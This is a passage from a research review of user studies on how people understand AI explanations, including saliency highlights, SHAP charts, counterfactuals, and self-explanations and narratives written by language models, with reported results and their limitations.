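In both sets, participants without explanations did better than those in most, but not all, of the groups with them. None of the differences was significant, and with about 15 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Across all groups, participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones.

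People rated highlights from integrated gradients as the least helpful but were most accurate when they saw them. Pafla and colleagues suspect that unconvincing highlights made people read the passage more carefully. People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.38), though trust was bound to hurt performance when half of the AI's answers were wrong.

Highlighting didn't help here, although a simple reading of Fok and Weld's argument implies that it should have, because the passage contained the right answer. The passage also contained the wrong answers. For example, one question asked which title Genghis Khan received after his death, and one wrong answer was "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The passage does say that he was posthumously declared the dynasty's founder, but the title was Khagan. Highlighting the words about the dynasty makes the wrong answer look well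 supported. The highlights could also save little effort, because a 175-word passage is quick to read. Pafla and colleagues suggest that highlights might be more useful in longer texts.

### Boxed evidence on a page

*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Its system answers questions about scanned pages by first producing a heatmap of relevant areas, then drawing a red box where it predicts the answer will be, and finally reading the answer from that box alone.

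Seventeen people, 11 of them students, each judged six answers, of which four were right and two wrong. They accepted 88% of the right answers and 9% of the wrong ones, or about three of 34. In another six examples, they saw the box and the heatmap but not the system's answer. They worked out the right answer 88% of the time when the system had been right and 15% of the time when it had been wrong, and were much less confident in the second case. Most of the help seems to have come from the box. Participants gave an average of 6 out of 7 to the statement that the box helped them verify answers, but only 3.7 to the statement that the heatmap matched where they would have looked.

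The box resembles the route through the maze. It contains the answer itself, and anyone who can read can check it, whereas checking a bird's name requires knowing the species. When the system misread an expense of 10,596 as 10,646, the box was in the right place, and anyone who compared the two numbers could see the mistake. The boxes covered less than 3% of the page on average, so they could also save people from searching the whole page. However, the system is less accurate because it can't use anything outside the box. On one large benchmark it answered 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 80% for a model that read the whole page.

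The study had no group without explanations, so some of the participants' success may have come from reading the page themselves. The wrong answers may also have been easy to spot. Participants rated the boxes around them at only 2.9 out of 7, compared with 6.2 for the right answers, which suggests that many of the boxes were visibly in the wrong place. Indrehus and colleagues show another wrong answer whose box surrounds a plausible line of text, as in the Yuan dynasty example. Two examples are too few to tell how often people would catch this kind of mistake.

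## How presentation changes what people understand

Many earlier experiments changed an explanation's content and its form together. In the QCancer study, for example, the occlusion sentences differed from the SHAP charts in both method and format. To isolate the effect of form, researchers have to show the same scores in different ways. Other researchers take one explanation and add background information, more counterfactuals or a person who answers questions, among other things.

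### Highlighted words

When an explanation highlights text, a stronger colour means a higher importance score. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read the colours that way. Fifty crowd workers saw 150 short sentences from online reviews, with each word shaded in red, and rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The shading was based on random scores, so any effect of a word's length, meaning or position on the ratings had to come from the readers.

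Colour had by far the largest effect, as it should. But five other things also shifted the ratings:

| Property | Effect on the rating | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Word length | Rose up to about eight letters, then fell | A longer word fills a larger coloured box |
| Sentence length | Lower in longer sentences | More words show a wider range of colours |
| Colour rank in the sentence | Lower if other words were darker | People compared words with each other |
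| Emotional tone of the word | Higher for strongly positive or negative words | People mixed in their own opinion |
| Sentences already seen | Rose during the experiment | People held back high ratings at first |

Participants' comments support some of these reasons. One person rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they were "uncertain why the period at the end of the sentence would be important". If a network had relied on the full stop, this person would have discounted a correct explanation.

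Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, first with 25 German speakers and sentences for a fact-checking model, and then with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length distorted the ratings in all three experiments. Sentence length, colour rank and the number of sentences already seen each distorted them in two.

The third experiment also tested two remedies. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary highlighting, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with a small bar for each word. To correct the colours, Schuff and colleagues used the first experiment's results to predict how important each word would seem. Software then darkened the words that readers would probably underrate and lightened those they would overrate. The bars had a fixed scale and took up the same space for long and short words.

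The bars removed the effect of word length. The corrected colours removed the drift in ratings over time, but replaced the distortion from word length with a new one that was just as bad. Most of the other distortions remained with both remedies. Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to stop people from judging words relative to each other, but people still did. Corrected colours also no longer match the scores, so they would mislead a reader who took them literally.

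The experiments could show that irrelevant properties shift people's ratings, but not which ratings were wrong, because no rating from 1 to 7 is correct for a given shade of red. Participants also didn't have to predict the model's output, so it's unclear whether shifts of this size would lead to wrong predictions.

### Neighbouring words

People read many words as parts of phrases, but most text highlighting scores each word separately. If the highlighting shades "New" darkly and "York" lightly, a reader may not interpret the two scores independently. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. They used sentences from Wikipedia, showing random scores to 64 people and SHAP scores to another 36.

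With random scores, people rated a word's importance closer to the score of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase. A highly scored "New", for example, would make "York" seem more important. Unrelated neighbours made a word seem more different from them than it was. With SHAP scores, however, the word on the right in a phrase could move the rating either towards or away from that neighbour's score, depending on how strongly the rated word was coloured.

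Some of these effects were only just significant, and the pattern changed with the source of the scores. The experiments are good evidence that neighbouring words can influence ratings, but a designer couldn't use them to predict which words people will overrate. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations of text should keep scoring single words, but they did not test a display that scores whole phrases.

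### Bars, waterfalls and force plots

Suppose the average predicted price of a house is $300,000. For one house, SHAP adds $50,000 for the number of rooms and subtracts $20,000 for the local crime rate, which gives a prediction of $330,000. SHAP software can draw this in three ways:

- A bar chart draws both bars from the same zero line, one to the right and one to the left.
- A waterfall plot starts the first bar at $300,000 and ends it at $350,000. The second bar starts there and runs back to $330,000.
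- A force plot puts everything on one horizontal line, with the increases and decreases pushing against each other from opposite sides of the prediction.

A waterfall plot shows that the scores add up to the prediction, while a bar chart leaves readers to work this out themselves. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, therefore expected waterfall and force plots to work better than bar charts, and wrote a quiz that should have favoured those two plots.

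The first experiment had 267 online participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The model predicted house prices in Boston from 12 features and combined many decision trees. Each person saw two of the three charts, each for a different house, and answered nine questions about each one. Two questions asked whether a feature was among the most important. Four were about whether features raised or lowered the price, and three were about how the scores combined. These are the estimated percentages of correct answers for a typical participant, calculated from the study's regression coefficients:

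| Questions about | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important features | 87 | 88 | 77 |
| Raising or lowering the price | 44 | 47 | 44 |
| Combining scores | 49 | 56 | 40 |

When people saw their first chart, waterfall plots had no significant advantage over bar charts, even for questions about combining scores. People did slightly better with waterfall plots only if they had already practised on another chart. They did worse with force plots, mainly when they saw those first. They also rated force plots as less informative and took longer to find the most important features in them.

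Specific design choices could have caused these results. The waterfall plot ran from bottom to top, and the force plot put increases on the left, while the other charts put them on the right. Collaris and colleagues reversed both arrangements in a second experiment with 279 people, and scores hardly changed. The force plot's disadvantage seemed smaller, though not significantly so. Force plots were also the only charts with a horizontal layout, which may have been less familiar. The evidence against force plots is therefore weaker than the evidence that waterfall plots add little to bar charts.

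In this study, people who found a chart more informative also tended to score higher. However, in the two experiments combined, people who reported knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower.

None of the charts stopped participants from reading too much into the SHAP scores, and rearranging the same bars can't correct this mistake. Two questions asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, which SHAP scores can't show. Even so, 91% of participants answered that the price would rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, such as the assumption that more crime makes a house cheaper.

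The quiz tested whether people could read a chart while looking at it. They did not have to predict the price of another house, so the results don't show whether they learned how the model works from any of the charts.

### Words, pictures and both

Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021), in *Visual, Textual or Hybrid*, tested visual and textual explanations on experts and lay users. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but understood them significantly worse. When the researchers combined the two forms, lay users understood the combination significantly better than the visual explanations and did not find it harder to use. This result supports adding text to a chart more strongly than it supports adding a chart to text.

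It also shows the risk of letting lay users choose the format they prefer. In other experiments, the format mainly affected speed, as with VanNostrand and colleagues' number lines, or confidence, which Delaunay's charts raised in some people.

### Background information and things to explore

A list of SHAP scores can confuse readers who don't know why the model uses a feature. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) tested two additions to such a list with 80 people who knew little about AI or insurance, in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*. Participants advised a fictional woman who wanted to understand the price of insuring the car she shared with her daughter. The price came from two statistical models, not a neural network. Every version of the study website showed each feature on a card, with its SHAP score given as an increase or decrease in the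 price.

Some participants also got background information. An introduction explained how the system calculated the price and how to read the cards. On each card, an insurance expert explained how that feature can affect the price in general. An extra card pointed out that the model did not use Marianne's gender, although the form had asked for it.

Others could explore by sorting the cards, for instance to start with the features Marianne could change, and by opening a page that showed what she would pay if one feature were different, such as the model of her car. A third group got both additions, and a fourth got neither.

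The quiz had 22 statements, each to be marked "true", "false" or "I don't know". The satisfaction ratings are from Bove's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, which covers the same experiment.

| Version | Correct answers (of 22) | Satisfaction (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
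| With background information | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| With ways to explore | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Background information and exploring both significantly raised satisfaction. Background information increased the number of correct answers by about one, but this narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), and exploring did not increase the number. A designer who went by satisfaction would choose the version with both additions, although people scored highest with background information alone.

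The result for exploring is surprising because Cheng and colleagues had found that people understood a model better when they could change its inputs. Bove suggests that people expect little openness from insurers and may have been pleased to get any. The quiz may also have missed what people learned, because they could answer it without the prices for other cars shown on the extra pages. It covered which facts affected Marianne's price, in which direction, and whether they would affect another person differently.

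### One counterfactual or 23

A single counterfactual may suggest a change that the reader cannot make. Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023) tested whether showing several would help in *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*. They analysed answers from 109 participants, who read that a random forest had rejected a loan application from Swann, a freelance graphic designer. One group saw one counterfactual and another saw 23, each changing at most two features. A third group saw the same 23 with tools for comparing them, including filters and a rating of how feasible each change was.

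On seven questions that everyone could answer from the screen, people shown one counterfactual got 4.16 right on average. Those shown 23 got 5.14, and those who also had the comparison tools got 5.0, both significantly higher than with one counterfactual. Satisfaction was low in every group, and only the group with the tools was significantly more satisfied than the group with one counterfactual. On a longer quiz, the tools made no difference to understanding.

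In their written answers, 15 of the people who saw 23 counterfactuals made a new mistake by treating changes from different counterfactuals as if they belonged together. One advised Swann to borrow less, find a new job and wait ten years, although these changes came from three separate counterfactuals and each was enough for approval. This mistake makes getting the loan seem much harder than it is. The counterfactuals also don't show whether the model would approve the loan if Swann made all three changes at once.

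However, people who saw more counterfactuals relied less on their own ideas about lending. In the group that saw one counterfactual, 21 people suggested reasons or changes that were not in the explanation, such as opening a savings account. In the group that saw 23, 15 people did so, and in the group that also had the tools, 11 did. The tools also seemed to help people pick out realistic changes. Ten people did this with the tools, compared with four without them.

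A list of 23 is long, and 17 people in each group shown a larger display complained of complexity. Bove did not test a shorter list, so the best number could be much smaller. The search method was also poorly suited to the random forest and produced some implausible suggestions, which may have lowered satisfaction.

### Asking an expert

A reader who doesn't know what the colours in a fixed explanation mean can't ask about them. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) measured how much being able to ask questions helps. Their 120 participants came from many university subjects, including 55 from the humanities or social sciences.

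Participants saw five photographs. Three neural networks had given each photograph the same correct label, but each network had a different saliency map. Participants had to use the maps to choose the network that would be most accurate on new photographs. Half of them then spent about 15 minutes typing questions about another map to what they believed was a chatbot, but a human expert wrote the replies. The others spent that time reading the same explanation by themselves. Everyone then took the same test again.

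| Maps and activity | Correct choices, before and after | Felt understanding (1–7), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.03 → 5.30 |
| LIME, reading | 37% → 40% | 4.57 → 4.60 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.17 → 5.43 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% → 79% | 4.07 → 4.40 |

Conversation significantly improved the choices, but reading did not. People who read about LIME found it slightly less useful afterwards. Conversation also raised trust in the explanations by almost 0.8 points on the same scale.

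How well people felt they understood each kind of map was a poor guide to how well they could use it. After a conversation, people felt they understood LIME almost as well as Grad-CAM, but they chose the right network 53% of the time with LIME and 92% with Grad-CAM. Guessing would have been right 33% of the time.

The task was easier than real use because Zhang and colleagues had picked photographs for which the better network also had the more sensible map. Participants could do well by learning that a good map covers several distinctive parts of the animal and avoids the background. With ordinary maps, this rule could lead people to trust a network for the wrong reason, and the extra trust would then do harm.

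Participants asked 397 questions, which show what the static explanation had left out. Many were about basic ideas, such as what a deep learning model is, or what an explanation method is and how it works. Participants also asked what the colours meant and requested different explanations. A designer could answer the most common questions in advance, but the experiment doesn't show whether written answers would help as much as a conversation.

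### Advice for designers

Evidence for a design choice is strong if several independent teams have found that the choice improves measured understanding in studies with lay users and neural networks. None of the choices below meets that standard. Evidence is moderate if at least one controlled experiment that tested understanding supports the choice, and weak if the support is borderline, indirect or limited to how people read a single score.

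| Choice | Evidence that it helps understanding | Effect on how people feel |
|---|---|---|
| Use a bar chart for attributions, not a force plot | Moderate for reading the chart | Bars seem more informative |
| Add a written explanation to a chart | Moderate | No loss in ease of use |
| Offer several counterfactuals | Moderate | No clear gain in satisfaction unless people can also compare them |
| Let people question an expert | Moderate | Felt understanding and trust rise too |
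| Show word scores as bars instead of colours | Weak; removes only the effect of word length | Not tested |
| Explain why the model uses each feature | Weak; the gain narrowly missed significance | **Satisfaction rises without a clear gain in understanding** |
| Add sorting and examples with other values to a list of scores | None in the insurance experiment | **Satisfaction rises without a gain in understanding** |
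| Replace text with charts | None; lay users did worse with visual explanations | **Lay users prefer them, and confidence can rise** |

Two easy additions are worth testing separately. A display with several counterfactuals could include a note that each one is enough by itself to change the prediction, and a chart of SHAP scores could include a note that it doesn't show what would happen if a feature increased. Both notes would address mistakes that many participants made.

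## Explanations written by language models

In the experiment on follow-up questions, a human expert had to write every reply. A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, can write explanations for anyone at any time. Readers of these explanations don't have to interpret colours or bars, but they can't tell from the fluent prose where the content came from.

### Three texts that look alike

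A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and each new piece depends on everything already written, so the order of the text matters.

A self-explanation is a model's account of its own answer. A self-explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it. It may still reflect what caused the answer, because the same network produced both, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

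Many models now generate reasoning text before they answer. This text is part of the computation, because the model uses it as input when generating the answer. But a sentence may influence the answer in ways that have little to do with its meaning, and much of what the network calculates never appears in the text. Users often don't see the reasoning text itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries of it, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). A summary written afterwards plays no part in producing the answer.

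A narrative is a language model's description of another model's prediction. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A model makes a prediction, SHAP scores the features, and software puts the largest scores into a prompt for a language model, which turns them into a short story of causes and effects. Only the scores connect the narrative to the prediction. They don't include reasons, so if the narrative explains why, for example, a high income lowered the predicted risk, that explanation comes from the language model's general knowledge.

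### Testing a self-explanation

Counterfactual simulation can test a self-explanation without anyone looking inside the model. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, give a simple case:

1. A user asks, "Do dolphins swim?" The model answers yes and gives the reason that all aquatic animals swim.
2. The user reads this reason and predicts the answer to "Do starfish swim?" Starfish are aquatic, so the prediction is yes.
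3. The user asks the model. If it answers no, the reason was a bad guide to the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

Researchers repeat this with many questions, both with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the gain in accuracy as a share of the possible improvement:

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

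With explanations from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, or about 35%.

### Results with models as predictors

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The questions in a pair usually differed in one or two facts. Five language models, rather than people, predicted the tested models' answers, and four of them were also among the 18 tested. Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, achieving 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

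Some of this gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without explanations, they too often predicted that altering the question would change the answer. Qwen3-32B, for example, predicted a change in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 20% after it was given the explanation. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often and gained only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. People may not have this bias.

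Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Predictors did slightly better with the model's own explanation, by 1.7 to 4.3 points on the same measure, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But explanations from unrelated models gave most of the same benefit, so much of that benefit came from sensible reasoning about the question.

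In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on the same records of how edits to a prompt had changed the behaviour of one of them. That model then predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did. The models were also poor at this before training. When asked whether removing a hint would change its answer, Qwen3-8B nearly always said yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B nearly always said no, although the right answer was yes in half of the cases.

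The real cause of a language model's mistake can be hard to guess. In one case, the language model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30 attempts.

### Errors in self-explanations

In 5% to 15% of Mayne and colleagues' cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The count includes cases they might have got wrong anyway, but some explanations were clearly misleading. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". A reader would expect it to continue again after the men and women changed places, but it chose to swerve into the men.

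Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%. Those from some smaller models made predictions worse than no explanation did.

Models can also explain an answer by writing a counterfactual, an edited version of the input that is meant to change the answer. Researchers can check it by running the model on the edited input. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models' edits changed the models' answers more often. One way of prompting produced smaller edits that agreed better with human reasons but changed the answer less often. Readers would probably have found those edits more convincing.

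### Results with people as predictors

People have gained much less than models in these tests. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. Their accuracy was 61.4% without GPT-4's explanation and 63.4% with it. With about 700 predictions in each condition, chance could easily account for this difference. However, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

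The volunteers' comments show how explanations helped or misled them. Some found a rule in the explanation and applied it correctly to the follow-up. Others abandoned a correct prediction because of a detail that seemed relevant. One person reasoned that the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, "so police officers will be judged dangerous".

The same study gave the task to two language models, using explanations from three models. The weaker predictor gained about 31 points on average and the stronger one about 15. On questions that people had also answered, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A large gain for a simulated user is therefore weak evidence that a person would benefit, even setting aside the shortcuts that Poché and colleagues found.

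Limpijankit and colleagues had people check longer outputs from GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have far surpassed. If the model's explanation for a news summary was that a summary should include the key event, annotators checked whether its summary of another article included that article's key event. On average, 81% to 89% of the expected items appeared in news summaries, but only 51% to 59% in answers to medical questions. The annotators checked a list rather than making free predictions, and no group worked without explanations, so the study measures how well the model kept to its explanations more than how much readers learned from them.

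### Can people follow reasoning text?

Reasoning text looks like a record of how a model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influenced later ones. They used texts that two models had written about school maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the deleted one had influenced it.

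The 80 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree. In each of 50 questions, they had to pick the one influential sentence out of four. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50%. People with a background in science or technology did no better than the others.

In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting an obvious choice, the earlier sentence that gives the same distance, made no difference.

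The test is a form of occlusion, so it can miss information that the input gives more than once, as in the two-word review, where deleting either "great" or "superb" changes nothing. The maths problem also gave the distance elsewhere, so the model could probably still use it when the earlier sentence was deleted. A participant who chose the obvious sentence may therefore have been right that the model used this information. The experiment shows that people can't predict the effects of single deletions, but not that they misunderstand the model's reasoning altogether.

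### Attributions in words against the model's own reasons

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared the reasons language models gave for their own answers with attributions turned into sentences. Three small language models answered questions about short passages. The attribution method altered parts of each passage to find which sentence or word had most influenced the answer. A fixed template then put the result into words, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or another language model rewrote it more fluently.

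The predictor was a language model, GPT-5 mini, and no people took part. It had to predict each model's exact answer to a different question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to its accuracy.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
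| Sentence and words, in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A stiff template that quoted a whole sentence was far more useful than a fluent rewriting, and also more useful than the reasons the models wrote after answering. Fluency is therefore a poor sign that an explanation is informative, at least for this predictor.

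Only part of the large gains from reasoning text reflects knowledge of the particular model. Llama's reasoning text added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama's answers, and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. Most of the text's value therefore seems to have come from working through the passage. In one example, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The passage did not mention this office, and the reasoning text included that fact, which nearly reveals the answer.

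The ranking may also depend on the task. In a comparison using the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with the explanations shown to users more useful to predictors than the reasoning text, which was about five times as long.

### Which explanations people accept

In a May 2026 study, Palod and colleagues recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates, who knew some science but probably could not solve problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight of these problems with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct.

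One group of participants saw only the AI's answer. A second group also saw the reasoning text, and a third saw the answer with a summary of that text. A fourth group saw an explanation, written afterwards by another model, that argued for the answer. The last group saw arguments for and against the answer. After each judgment, participants rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

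| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

People who saw one-sided arguments rated them helpful most often and were the worst at spotting wrong answers. Those arguments had no connection with how the AI had reached its answer. The reasoning text did have such a connection, but people rated it helpful least often. Seeing arguments both for and against an answer protected people best from wrong answers.

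Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so these differences could be due to chance, even the one between 58.0% and 46.9%. Palod and colleagues conclude that the usual explanations increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that measure, the group without explanations did worst, at 47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% for the other groups. The explanations made people accept more answers, but most of the extra ones were right.

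People sometimes judged answers more accurately when they rated the reasoning text as unhelpful. When they rated it as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. These figures imply that they caught about one in six wrong answers when they rated the text as helpful and more than three quarters when they rated it as unhelpful.

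Palod and colleagues suggest that poor reasoning text made people suspicious, and slightly more than half of the answers that came with such text were wrong. Unconvincing text can therefore serve as a warning without explaining anything. However, people rated how helpful the text was after judging the answer, so their judgment may also have influenced the rating. Someone who had decided that an answer was wrong would have little reason to call its explanation helpful.

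### Narratives written from SHAP values

People seem to like narrative explanations, and some evidence suggests they learn from them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that Martens and colleagues found general users considered narratives more convincing than bare SHAP explanations in 93% of cases, and more convincing than bare counterfactuals in 90%. People who saw a narrative instead of SHAP output also tended to do much better on a test of how the model reasoned. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports that people rated SHAP charts as easier to understand with added text, but the study had only seven participants and did not test their understanding.

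*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) reported less favourable results from five experiments with narratives about a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the narratives and were also the only participants, so the results don't directly show how lay users would respond.

In the placebo experiment, participants estimated how far each forecast was from the true value by choosing one of four ranges. They always saw the features, the SHAP values and the model's overall accuracy. Some also saw a narrative about that forecast, and others saw a placebo, which was a narrative about a different week.

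| Narrative | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | .450 | 3.81 |
| About this forecast | .479 | 3.95 |
| About a different week | .458 | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. The real narrative raised confidence significantly, while the placebo's effect on confidence narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content. The figures fit this conclusion, but the increases were small, and in another of their experiments, adding a real narrative to the same numbers did not raise confidence significantly.

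The study's design also made narratives unlikely to help, because the participants could already read the SHAP values that the narratives mostly repeated. The results of Martens and colleagues suggest that lay users who can't make sense of a list of SHAP values have more to gain from a narrative.

The narratives did the clearest harm when the inputs were unusual. Lukassen and colleagues changed the household's past consumption to values that didn't fit the season, which made the forecasts unreliable. Participants recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a narrative and only 15% with one. The narratives described the resulting SHAP values accurately, but as if nothing were wrong. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative, but did not test this.
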